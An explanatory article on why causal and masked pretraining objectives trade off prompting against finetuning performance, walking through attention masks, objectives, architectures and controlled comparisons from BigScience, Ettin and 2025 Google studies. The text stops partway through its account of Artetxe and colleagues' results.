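# Why causal and bidirectional pretraining objectives trade off in-context learning against finetuning performance

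## Causal and bidirectional pretraining, and the ways their models are used

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses most of the computation. In this stage, they withhold part of a large body of unlabelled text and adjust the network's weights until it predicts the withheld part well. The pretraining objective is the rule for what to withhold and what to leave visible. Under causal language modelling (CLM), used for OpenAI's GPT models, the network predicts each word from the words before it. Under masked language modelling (MLM), used for Google's BERT, it predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. CLM models tend to do best when a user simply puts a task into a prompt, while MLM models tend to do best after further training on labelled examples.

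### Tokens, attention and the attention mask

A network works on numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split into pieces. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), "beautiful" stays one token, while "Leiden" becomes "Lei" and "den".

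Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at a position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

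Attention is a weighted average. If xⱼ is the vector that enters a layer at position j, the output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The weights wᵢⱼ depend on the text itself. The network scores how well position i matches position j, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. (Real transformers average transformed copies of the vectors and run several such averages side by side, but the principle is the same.)

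The attention mask determines which positions each position may read from, by forcing some of the attention weights to zero. A causal mask sets wᵢⱼ to zero whenever j is greater than i, so that no position reads anything to its right. With bidirectional attention, every position reads every other. A prefix mask combines the two. For a prefix of k tokens, position i may read position j if j ≤ i or j ≤ k. The mask has no learned parameters, so a developer can switch a trained network from one pattern to another without altering anything else, though the network may no longer work well.

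The word "mask" has two meanings here, and a model can have either kind of mask without the other. An attention mask stops some positions from reading others, whereas masked language modelling removes words from the input.

### Four pretraining objectives

For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the CLM loss is

L(CLM) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each token adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so training raises the probability of the tokens that occur in the text. By the chain rule of probability, the sum equals the negative log-probability of the entire text. A model trained with CLM can therefore compute the probability of any continuation of any prompt without further training.

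A network with bidirectional attention would learn nothing useful from this loss. The position that should predict a word could read that word directly, or pick it up in a deeper layer from a neighbour that had already read it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, therefore took the answers out of the input. Their MLM loss is

L(MLM) = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃)

where i runs only over the chosen positions and x̃ is the corrupted text. BERT's training procedure chooses 15% of positions at random. It replaces the token there with a special mask token in 80% of cases, with a random token in 10%, and leaves it alone in the remaining 10%. The complication has a reason: the mask token never appears in the texts a model meets later, and a network that had only ever made predictions at mask tokens would face an unfamiliar kind of input.

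Prefix language modelling splits the text at some point k. The model processes the first k tokens with bidirectional attention and predicts the rest from left to right. The loss is the CLM loss without its first k terms, because bidirectional attention would let the model see the prefix tokens it had to predict.

Span corruption comes from T5, a model that Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built to compare methods systematically in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The objective removes short runs of tokens from the text, replaces each run with a numbered marker, and trains the model to generate the missing runs. For example, removing 15% of a 500-token passage in 25 runs takes out 75 tokens, an average of three per run.

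Raffel and colleagues illustrate these objectives with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", in which every word is one token. The table adapts their example but hides more than the usual 15% of the tokens, so that the patterns are visible in a ten-word sentence.

| Objective | Input | Targets | What each position may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | The whole sentence, behind a start marker | All ten words, each predicted from the position before it | Itself and everything to its left |
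| Prefix language modelling | Thank you for inviting | me to your party last week | Prefix words read the whole prefix; later words read the prefix, themselves and the words before them |
| MLM | Thank you (mask) (mask) me to your party apple week | "for", "inviting" and "last", each at its own position | All ten positions |
| Span corruption | Thank you (gap 1) me to your party (gap 2) week | (gap 1) for inviting (gap 2) last (end) | Input tokens read the whole input; output tokens read the whole input and the output so far |

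The objectives in the table treat the word "inviting" differently. Under CLM, the model predicts it from "Thank you for" only. Under MLM, the model sees most of the sentence, including "party", but "for" is hidden too, and the model predicts the two words separately, so neither prediction can use the other. Under span corruption, the model sees the text on both sides and can also use "for" to predict "inviting", because it writes its output from left to right and "for" comes first. In the prefix example, "inviting" is part of the prefix, so the model reads it and doesn't predict it. The objectives also differ in how many tokens carry a loss, which in the table's examples is ten, six, three and six.

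Names for these objectives vary between papers. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) call CLM "full language modeling" and span corruption "masked language modeling."

### Four architectures

An encoder, such as BERT, uses bidirectional attention throughout. It returns one vector for each input token, so it is well suited to labelling text but awkward for writing text whose length differs from the input's. A causal decoder applies the causal mask throughout and writes by predicting a token, appending it to the text and repeating. The GPT models work this way. According to van Duijn and colleagues, most large language models today do too.

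The causal mask limits how a model represents its input, which Raffel and colleagues illustrate with translation. When a causal decoder processes the English sentence "That is good", its vector for "That" cannot include information from "good", even though the whole sentence is available before translation begins. The German words that follow can attend to all three English words, but the vector for each English word is built only from that word and the ones before it. A non-causal decoder removes this limit with a prefix mask, which allows bidirectional attention on the input and keeps causal attention on the output.

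An encoder-decoder such as T5 does the same with two separate stacks of layers. One stack processes the input bidirectionally, and the other generates the output from left to right while also attending to the first stack's results. An encoder-decoder with L layers in each stack has roughly as many parameters as a decoder with 2L layers but needs about as much computation as a decoder with L layers, because each token passes through only one of the stacks. Comparisons between encoder-decoders and decoders can therefore match parameters or computation, but not both.

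Architecture and objective are partly independent choices. Raffel and colleagues also trained a causal decoder on span corruption by joining the corrupted input and its targets into one text.

### Ways of using a pretrained model

Suppose we want a pretrained model to decide whether the sentence "I hate pigeons" implies, contradicts or leaves open the sentence "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity". The model hasn't been trained specifically on this task, but there are several ways to get an answer from it, with quite different requirements.

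Zero-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights and gives it no examples. The user writes the task as text, such as the first sentence, then the second, then "True, false or neither? Answer:". A program then picks the permitted answer that the model rates the most probable continuation, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* to test GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so for most tasks the team compared the probability per token. On three datasets, they divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which cancels the advantage of common phrases. They also replaced labels such as 0 and 1 with words such as "False" and "True", since a CLM model can only use a label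 that makes sense as text.

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. GPT-3 had a context window of 2,048 tokens, which typically fit 10 to 100 examples. The model processes the examples and the question in the same pass, without any training on the examples. In-context learning is any gain in accuracy that results from including them. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from pretraining.

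Finetuning does change the weights. The usual method for classification adds a small new layer, the classification head, on top of the pretrained network. In the first GPT, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, described in 2018, the head takes the final vector h at the last token of the input and computes

p(label | text) = softmax(hW)

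where W is a new matrix with one column for each label. Training on labelled examples then adjusts W and all the pretrained weights together, to make the correct labels more probable. BERT's head does the same with a special token at the start of the text. The placement follows from the masks. In a causal decoder only the last position has read the whole input; in an encoder every position has, so the first will do. The head itself is tiny. For three labels on the smaller BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries, it adds 2,304 weights to a network of 110 million. Nearly everything a finetuned classifier can do therefore rests on the vectors that pretraining produced, and on how readily they adapt.

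Some tasks need a decision at every token, such as marking where the answer to a question begins and ends in a passage. For these tasks, the head uses the vector at each token, and in a causal decoder that vector contains nothing about the tokens that follow. T5 uses no task-specific heads. Finetuning trains it to write the label, "entailment" in the pigeon example, as ordinary output.

Multitask finetuning combines finetuning with prompting. Developers rewrite many labelled datasets as prompts with answers, train the model on all of them, and then test it on tasks that it was not trained on. The test again uses zero-shot prompting, with no examples and no further training, but the model has already been trained extensively to follow prompts. Wang and colleagues followed the recipe of T0, a model from 2021, and finetuned on 13 billion tokens after pretraining on 168 billion.

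### From BERT to GPT-3

The first GPT, a causal decoder with finetuning, set new records on 9 of the 12 tasks that Radford and colleagues tried. BERT overtook it within the year. The smaller BERT was the same size as GPT and had a similar architecture apart from the attention mask. After finetuning, it averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 75.1 for GPT. But BERT had also pretrained on Wikipedia as well as books, and on an extra task of judging whether one sentence follows another. To remove these differences, Devlin and colleagues trained two more models on the same data without the extra task, one with MLM and one from left to right. The left-to-right model did worse on all five tasks they report. The gap was half a point on sentiment classification, 9 points on recognising paraphrases (77.5 against 86.5) and 10 on finding answers in a passage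 (77.8 against 87.9). Adding a bidirectional layer on top of the left-to-right model raised its answer-finding score to 84.9 but did not improve its paraphrase score. The experiment changed both the objective and the attention mask, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

Raffel and colleagues then compared objectives within one encoder-decoder, again after finetuning. A BERT-style objective scored 82.96 on GLUE and 69.85 on the harder SuperGLUE, while prefix language modelling scored 80.69 and 65.27. The two were nearly equal on translation. By 2020, MLM looked like the clear choice for finetuning, but GPT-3 shifted interest towards prompting. GPT-3 was a causal decoder with 175 billion parameters. With 32 examples per task in the prompt and no finetuning, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, ahead of the 69.0 of BERT-Large finetuned on the full training data, though the best finetuned system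 scored 89.0. GPT-3 also had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large, so the result is evidence for scale and prompting far more than for CLM as an objective. Brown and colleagues tested no bidirectional models. They chose CLM because it makes both generating text and computing its probability straightforward, but they suspected that it hurt performance on some tasks. For example, GPT-3 was at chance when judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which involves looking back and comparing. They conjectured that a bidirectional model of the same size would finetune better, and hoped that someone would find a way to combine the strengths of both.

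### The claim to be explained

Their conjecture has since become a general claim that pretraining with CLM produces a better model for prompting, while pretraining with MLM produces a better model for finetuning, so a developer who chooses either objective gives up some performance in the other use. The claim most often rests on an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who found that the ranking of objectives reverses when multitask finetuning comes between pretraining and the test.

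The claim depends on three measurements that the literature often conflates: zero-shot prompting, few-shot learning and finetuning. Brown and colleagues noted that some authors had used "zero-shot" even for prompts full of examples, because the weights stay fixed. On the Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to, GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no examples and 88.6% with many, so it did the task well but learned nothing measurable from the prompt. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, examples raised its score from 14.4% to 41.5%. A zero-shot score, whether high or low, therefore does not show whether a model can learn in context. Wang and colleagues tested their models without examples in the prompt, so their reversal concerns only zero-shot performance before and after multitask finetuning. Separate experiments are needed to test whether CLM also has an advantage in learning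 from examples.

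## What controlled comparisons found

Wang and colleagues compared models that differed in architecture and objective but were trained on the same data with nearly the same amount of compute. They were part of BigScience, an open research collaboration that needed to choose a design for a very large language model it was preparing to train.

### Six models before and after multitask finetuning

The study crossed three architectures (causal decoder, non-causal decoder and encoder-decoder) with two kinds of objective. One was span corruption. The other was plain language modelling, in whatever form the architecture allows: CLM for the causal decoder, and prefix language modelling for the other two. The team trained one model for each of the six combinations on 168 billion tokens of C4, a collection of filtered web text. Each run took about 15 petaflop-days. (A petaflop-day is one day of work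 at 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

To equalize computation, the team gave the decoders 24 layers and 4.8 billion parameters, and the encoder-decoders 48 layers and 11 billion. The team also matched the number of tokens that the models processed, but not the number of supervised tokens, which is highest under causal language modeling.

The team tested every model zero-shot on two suites. EAI-Eval has 31 datasets with one prompt each, modeled on OpenAI's prompts for GPT-3. T0-Eval has 11 datasets with several prompts each, and a model's score on a dataset is its median accuracy across the prompts. Nearly all the T0-Eval datasets also appear in EAI-Eval, with differently worded prompts. The team then finetuned every model on T0's training tasks and tested again. Three EAI-Eval datasets are among those training tasks, so not all the tasks in the second round were new to the models.

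The table gives average accuracy in percent. The first column comes from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. Before finetuning, Wang and colleagues report scores for the span-corruption models only at that stage.

| Model | EAI-Eval before finetuning, 84B tokens | EAI-Eval before finetuning, 168B tokens | EAI-Eval after finetuning | T0-Eval after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder, CLM | 42.4 | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
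| Causal decoder, span corruption | 37.8 | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder, prefix language modelling | 42.2 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder, span corruption | 37.7 | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, prefix language modelling | 39.6 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder, span corruption | 34.6 | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Chance | 32.9 | 32.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 |

Before finetuning, the causal decoder trained with causal language modeling scored highest, just ahead of the non-causal decoder and well ahead of the encoder-decoder. After finetuning, the encoder-decoder trained with span corruption led on both suites, a reversal that later papers cite.

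### How far the ranking reverses

The main results before finetuning leave out all three span-corruption models, on the grounds that this objective alone does not produce a model fit for prompting. The encoder-decoder that won after finetuning was one of these omitted models. The encoder-decoder that came last before finetuning, with 39.9, was trained with prefix language modelling, and it also came last after finetuning.

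The halfway checkpoint allows a cleaner test because all six models have scores there both before and after finetuning. Before finetuning, the encoder-decoder with span corruption was in last place, less than two points above chance. Multitask finetuning raised its EAI-Eval score by 14.4 points to 49.0, tying it for first with the causal decoder with CLM. The causal decoder gained 6.6 points. On T0-Eval, the finetuned encoder-decoder had a clear lead, scoring 56.5 to the causal decoder's 49.9.

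A near-chance initial score does not necessarily mean that the model had learned little. Span corruption trains a model to fill marked gaps, and a test prompt has none, so the model faces an unfamiliar format. But this unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the low score. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of T5 that Google had pretrained with span corruption on 1.28 trillion tokens and then with prefix language modelling, which trains a model to continue text, on another 131 billion. It scored only 39.0 on EAI-Eval. T0, which adds multitask finetuning to the same pretrained model, scored 52.2 on EAI-Eval and 62.5 on T0-Eval. Multitask finetuning therefore gave the encoder-decoder something that the additional text prediction had not.

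A large lead did not turn into a large deficit on either suite. On T0-Eval, the final gap was large, at 9.2 points, but there was no initial ranking to overturn. The three models tested before finetuning scored 42.4, 41.8 and 41.7, and chance was 41.7. On EAI-Eval, the causal decoder had a real lead before finetuning, but the encoder-decoder's final advantage was 0.9 points. A gap that small could easily be noise, because each combination had only one training run.

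Wang and colleagues looked into why the suites disagree and found that the choice of tasks matters more than the wording of the prompts. Brown and colleagues had tuned the EAI-Eval prompts by hand to maximize GPT-3's performance, often by presenting a task as text to be continued. Volunteers wrote the T0-Eval prompts to be varied and natural, and these tend to explain the task. The EAI-Eval wording could therefore have favored causal decoders. To check, the team applied the EAI-Eval prompts both to the tasks that T0-Eval includes and to those it lacks. The encoder-decoders still did relatively better on the T0-Eval tasks, and the causal decoders on the others.

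Wang and colleagues attribute much of the causal decoder's strength outside the T0-Eval tasks to LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, the same kind of prediction that CLM trains a model to make. LAMBADA cannot explain the causal decoder's whole lead over the encoder-decoder before finetuning, which was 4.3 points averaged over 31 datasets, because even a 100-point gap on a single dataset would move that average by only 3.2 points.

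The encoder-decoder also has more than twice as many parameters as the decoders, a complication that comparing the decoders with each other avoids. The non-causal decoder with span corruption trailed the causal decoder with CLM by 4.7 points on EAI-Eval at the halfway checkpoint, but after finetuning it led by 0.6 points on EAI-Eval and 3.8 on T0-Eval. At equal size and equal computation, the ranking still reverses, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline comparison.

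Masking improved scores after finetuning only in models with bidirectional attention on the input, so it does not explain the reversal on its own either. In the causal decoder, replacing causal language modelling (CLM) with span corruption lowered the scores by 3.3 points on EAI-Eval and 1.1 on T0-Eval. Replacing prefix language modelling with span corruption raised them by 2.1 and 1.2 in the non-causal decoder, and by 7.1 and 14.8 in the encoder-decoder. Part of this difference may come from the baselines, because CLM computes a loss on about twice as many tokens as prefix language modelling and is therefore harder to beat.

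The two decoders trained with span corruption shared an objective, a size and a number of supervised tokens, and differed only in the attention mask. The non-causal decoder scored 3.9 points higher on EAI-Eval and 4.9 points higher on T0-Eval. The causal decoder could still use words from both sides of a gap when filling it, because the whole corrupted text comes before the answers, but it lacked bidirectional attention while processing that text.

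### BigScience's choice for BLOOM

BigScience had a budget of one million hours on A100 graphics processors, enough for one large model. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain that they chose a causal decoder with CLM because it had the best zero-shot scores straight after pretraining. They knew that multitask finetuning favoured an encoder-decoder with span corruption, but they did not evaluate performance after finetuning because they expected few people to finetune a model with more than 100 billion parameters, given the difficulty. They also kept open the option of converting the decoder later, since Wang and colleagues had found that further pretraining with span corruption could do this with little additional compute.

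Le Scao and colleagues also did not test few-shot prompting. One reason they gave was that zero-shot and few-shot scores had a correlation of 0.93 across model sizes in the GPT-3 results. This argument works for choosing among similar models but is weak for choosing an objective, because every GPT-3 model was a causal decoder trained with causal language modeling. The correlation therefore can't be used to predict whether another objective would change the balance between zero-shot and few-shot performance.

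The finished model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's main paper, adds that every leading language model above 100 billion parameters was then a causal decoder, even though Raffel and colleagues had found encoder-decoders better for finetuning. BigScience later finetuned BLOOM on prompts from 83 datasets in 46 languages to produce BLOOMZ, although other designs had performed better in its own experiments with this kind of finetuning.

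### Encoders and decoders with the same recipe

Wang and colleagues omitted encoders, which are awkward to prompt, and did no finetuning on single tasks. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) covered both encoders and single-task finetuning with Ettin, a suite of models that pairs an encoder trained with MLM with a causal decoder trained with CLM. The models in each pair have the same number of layers, the same widths and the same training data in the same phases, and differ only in the objective and the attention mask.

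The pairs come in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Five trained on 2 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as in the BigScience study. The largest pair trained on about 667 billion, a third as many as the others, because the team ran short of computing time. For most of the encoders' training, 30% of tokens were masked, twice the rate in BERT.

A shared recipe could still favor encoders or decoders. Weller and colleagues took theirs from ModernBERT, a strong recent encoder, so the decoders were more likely to suffer, but they seem not to have. The 1-billion-parameter decoder averaged 59.0 on ten zero-shot tasks, compared with 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The encoders were competitive too, with the 150-million-parameter model scoring 88.9 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 for the ModernBERT of similar size.

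The table shows three results for each pair. The team finetuned the models for MNLI, a classification task like the pigeon example, and for MS MARCO, a retrieval task in which the model ranks passages by relevance to a query. The MS MARCO score is higher when relevant passages are near the top. The last pair of columns shows the average over the ten zero-shot tasks, which the paper calls generative although most are multiple-choice.

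| Parameters | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Retrieval, encoder | Retrieval, decoder | Generative average, encoder | Generative average, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
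| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

The encoders lead on both finetuned tasks at every size, and the decoders lead on the generative average at every size. On MNLI, the 150M encoder outscores the 400M decoder, 89.2 to 88.2, despite having less than half the parameters, but the 32M encoder scores slightly below the 68M decoder. The encoder's MNLI lead over the same-size decoder shrinks from 3.6 points at 150M to 1.9 at 1B. Scale might be closing the gap, but the largest pair also had a shorter training run, which could have hurt the encoder more because MLM computes a loss on fewer tokens. The decoders' lead on the generative average grows steadily with size, from 1.3 points to 8.3.

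The comparison by Weller and colleagues is the clearest evidence that the trade-off between finetuning and prompting performance exists in otherwise identical models. It doesn't show whether the objective or the attention mask causes the trade-off, because the two change together, as they did in the 2018 experiment by Devlin and colleagues. Weller and colleagues also trained the finished models further on the opposite objective, for up to 50 billion tokens, but this did not reliably close the gaps.

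The generative scores need more careful interpretation than the finetuned ones because the encoders could produce text only through a workaround. Weller and colleagues placed three mask tokens and an end-of-text marker after the prompt, had the encoder predict the first mask, wrote the prediction into the text, and repeated the procedure for the next token. This puts the encoder at a disadvantage because the masked tokens in pretraining were scattered through a text, with visible words on both sides, while here they are all at the end with nothing informative after them.

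The encoders had not learned when a text should stop, so their probabilities for the end-of-text marker were unreliable. To work around this, Weller and colleagues left the marker out of the score on LAMBADA and replaced it with a line break on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model must answer in its own words. They also think the method could be improved. The encoders' generative scores therefore depend on the workaround as well as the model, and a better method might raise them.

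The encoders still win some of these tasks. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, the 400M encoder scores 35.6 and the decoder 33.6. Smaller encoders lead by more (32.5 to 28.6 at 150M), but at 1B the decoder leads 39.7 to 37.3. OpenBookQA, another science question set, follows the same pattern. Weller and colleagues suggest that encoders do well on generative tasks that are closer to classification, and they also cite SciQ, a third science set. However, their task-by-task results for all the models swap the decoders' SciQ scores with those for another task, as a comparison with their main decoder results shows. With the scores corrected, the 400M encoder scores 65.6 on SciQ and the decoder 91.8.

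SciQ and TriviaQA account for most of the decoders' lead. At 400M, they contribute 38 of the 49 points separating the models' total scores across all ten tasks. On average across the other eight tasks, the encoder leads by 0.8 points at 150M, while the decoder leads by 1.3 at 400M and by 4.0 at 1B. The decoders' broad advantage in zero-shot prompting thus appears only in the larger models. In smaller models, their advantage depends on SciQ and TriviaQA, and TriviaQA needs the kind of free-form answer that the workaround handles worst.

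### Encoder-decoders retested in 2025

Like BigScience, the Ettin team put no examples in its prompts. Two 2025 Google studies, both with Biao Zhang as first author, did use few-shot prompts. They again compared encoder-decoders with causal decoders, but with far more data.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, pretrained causal decoders and encoder-decoders from scratch at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on 1.6 trillion tokens. The decoders used CLM. The encoder-decoders used prefix language modelling, with the first 1,024 tokens of each passage as input and the next 1,024 as output, so they computed a loss on half as many tokens. This time the two architectures had about the same number of parameters, and the decoder needed roughly twice as much computation. The team then finetuned both on FLAN, a collection of more than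 1,800 tasks, and tested them on 13 tasks with and without examples in the prompt. In a third version, the causal decoder switched to bidirectional attention on the input for finetuning and testing. The table gives the average scores at 8 billion parameters.

| Model, 8B parameters | Zero-shot, before finetuning | Few-shot, before finetuning | Zero-shot, after finetuning | Few-shot, after finetuning |
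|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 20.0 | 35.1 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Causal decoder | 31.1 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Causal decoder, bidirectional input attention from finetuning on | – | – | 63.0 | 62.5 |

The reversal holds here in a mild form, as the encoder-decoder roughly catches up with the causal decoder after finetuning. Before finetuning, the causal decoder leads by 11 points without examples and by 8 with them. After finetuning, the encoder-decoder is slightly ahead on both. Across the five sizes, the finetuned encoder-decoder beats the ordinary causal decoder at four sizes in zero-shot prompting and at three in few-shot prompting, mostly by small margins.

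Better text prediction does not fully explain the causal decoder's lead before finetuning. The 8B encoder-decoder and the 4B causal decoder predict held-out text about equally well, yet the decoder scores 28.1 against 20.0 in zero-shot prompting and 38.8 against 35.1 in few-shot prompting. After finetuning, the encoder-decoder leads by 5.1 and 4.1 points, respectively. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the decoder's early lead comes mostly from the resemblance between causal language modeling and the tests, not from greater ability.

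The few-shot results also complicate the claim about in-context learning. Before finetuning, examples in the prompt raised the 8B encoder-decoder's score by 15.1 points and the causal decoder's by 12.2. The encoder-decoder gained at least as much as the causal decoder at every size, and the two gains were level at 4B. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suspect that their zero-shot prompts did not suit the encoder-decoder, so some of its gain may come from the examples showing what form an answer should take. The causal decoder still had the higher few-shot score at every size above 150M.

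None of these models was pretrained with masking, so an encoder-decoder can catch up after finetuning without span corruption. This conflicts with the BigScience results, where the encoder-decoder with prefix language modelling finished last. The results also differ on the attention mask. Switching the causal decoder to bidirectional input attention for finetuning added 4.8 points to its zero-shot score at 8B, and this version had the best zero-shot score at all five sizes. When Wang and colleagues made the same switch, the score changed by one point on EAI-Eval and by almost nothing on T0-Eval. One possible reason is that a decoder needs long finetuning before it can exploit an unfamiliar mask, since the newer study finetuned for 190,000 steps and the older one for 10,000. The newer study also pretrained on nearly ten times as many tokens, and neither study includes an experiment that separates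 the effects of these differences.

The other study, *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025), is the work behind Google's T5Gemma models. The team copied the weights of a pretrained Gemma 2 decoder into both stacks of an encoder-decoder, gave the encoder bidirectional attention, and continued pretraining for up to 2 trillion tokens. These models are a poor test of pretraining objectives because they inherit what the decoder learned from CLM. But the team also trained encoder-decoders from scratch with prefix language modelling on 8 trillion tokens. The next table compares these with decoders from the same Gemma 2 framework. The scores before and after instruction tuning (further training on many kinds of requests with good answers) are averages over different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a stage are meaningful.

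| Parameters per stack | Before tuning, decoder | Before tuning, encoder-decoder | After tuning, decoder | After tuning, encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15M | 23.4 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 57M | 26.7 | 28.1 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 205M | 32.3 | 30.9 | 12.9 | 17.1 |
| 780M | 39.7 | 37.7 | 23.5 | 28.8 |
| 2B | 47.9 | 47.1 | 39.0 | 43.9 |

At the three larger sizes, the decoder scores higher before tuning and the encoder-decoder scores higher after it, as in the BigScience results. The 2B comparison after tuning is not exact, because the decoder also went through a round of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The encoder-decoders again have twice the parameters for similar computation. Finetuning the 780M models on individual SuperGLUE tasks gave the encoder-decoder an even larger advantage, 79.5 to 69.2.

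With a bidirectional encoder, the converted 2B model scored 49.7 before tuning and 46.4 after, compared with 45.6 and 41.7 with a causal mask in the encoder. The causal version was worse than the original Gemma decoder before tuning but 2.7 points better after it. Bidirectional attention therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 7.4 points by which the converted model beat the original decoder after tuning. The rest may come from the additional parameters or the further pretraining.

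Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues also varied the objective during conversion while keeping the architecture fixed. They compared prefix language modelling with UL2, a mixture of gap-filling tasks of varying difficulty. UL2 scored higher on SuperGLUE at most sizes (90.5 against 88.3 for the tuned 2B model), while prefix language modelling scored higher on the instruction-tuning tests at most sizes (46.4 against 42.4 for the same model). This resembles the trade-off between causal and bidirectional objectives, even though both models had bidirectional attention on the input. But the prefix models also learned from the predictions of a larger teacher model and the UL2 models did not, so the objective may not explain all of the difference.

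The same paper gives a reason not to choose a design by its scores before finetuning. Across all the models, the rank correlation between scores before and after instruction tuning was 0.97, mainly because larger models scored higher both times. Among models of the same size, it averaged 0.42. The correlation between the score before tuning and the SuperGLUE score after finetuning was 0.89 across all sizes but 0.05 within a size.

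## Bidirectional attention and bidirectional context as separate factors

"Bidirectional" can refer to either of two properties. A model has bidirectional context if it predicts a token using text on both sides of it, and bidirectional attention if all the tokens in some block can attend to each other. BERT has both and GPT has neither. A prefix language model has bidirectional attention on its prefix but predicts each token from the preceding text alone. A causal decoder that is given a text with gaps and then fills them has bidirectional context without bidirectional attention. Most of the comparisons so far changed both properties at once, but Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) varied them separately in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*.

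### Three settings and six objectives

Artetxe and colleagues define a pretraining objective by three numbers. For a text of n tokens:

- n_mask is the number of hidden tokens. A mask token replaces each of them and moves to the end of the text, but it keeps the position information of the place it came from.
- n_bidir is the length of an opening block with bidirectional attention. Token i may read token j if and only if j ≤ max(i, n_bidir), counting in the rearranged order. This is the prefix mask described earlier, with n_bidir as the length of the prefix.
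- n_predict is the number of tokens, counted from the end, that carry a loss. At a mask token the target is the hidden word, and at any other token it is the next word.

The sentence "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" has seven tokens if each word is one token, and the final target is an end marker after "heat". Under CLM, n_mask and n_bidir are 0 and n_predict is 7. The target at "She" is "loves", the target at "loves" is "summer", and so on up to the end marker. Since max(i, 0) is i, the attention mask is causal.

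For a fully masked objective like BERT's, suppose "loves" is the hidden word. The input becomes "She summer but dislikes the heat (mask)", where the mask token keeps the position information for second place. n_mask is 1, n_bidir is 7 because all seven tokens attend to each other, and n_predict is 1 because the only target is "loves". Moving the mask token to the end changes nothing here, because a network without a causal mask gets word order only from the position information.

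A hybrid objective with a prefix can use the same rearranged input with n_bidir set to 3. "She", "summer" and "but" attend to each other and contribute no loss. The remaining four tokens attend only leftwards, and all contribute to the loss. The model predicts the next token at "dislikes", "the" and "heat", and predicts "loves" at the mask token. Because the mask token comes last, it can attend to all six visible words, including the five that originally followed the gap. This is also true when n_bidir is 0, so the framework can give a model bidirectional context under a purely causal mask.

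The table lists the six objectives that the team tested.

| Objective | n_mask | n_bidir | n_predict | Closest relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 0 | 0 | n | GPT |
| Prefix | 0 | random, 1 to n | n − n_bidir | Prefix language modelling |
| Causal masked | about 15% of n | 0 | n_mask | – |
| Fully masked | about 15% of n | n | n_mask | BERT |
| Hybrid | about 15% of n | 0 | n | CM3, a 2022 model that fills gaps at the end of a text |
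| Hybrid with prefix | about 15% of n | random, 1 to n | the larger of n − n_bidir and n_mask | – |

Models trained with the prefix objective or either hybrid see each text with no masking and no prefix with a probability of one in ten, which gives them more training on ordinary CLM.

### Results from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters

The team trained 24 models, each on 100 billion tokens of English books, news and web text. They used five model sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, for four of the objectives, but only the two smallest, 125 and 355 million, for the prefix and causal masked objectives.

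CLM was best at predicting text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 11 corresponds to a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. At 6.7 billion parameters, perplexity was 11.44 for CLM, 12.03 for the hybrid and 12.86 for the hybrid with prefix. Zero-shot accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice tasks, was also best for CLM, at 69.0, compared with 67.8 for the hybrid and 67.2 for the hybrid with prefix.

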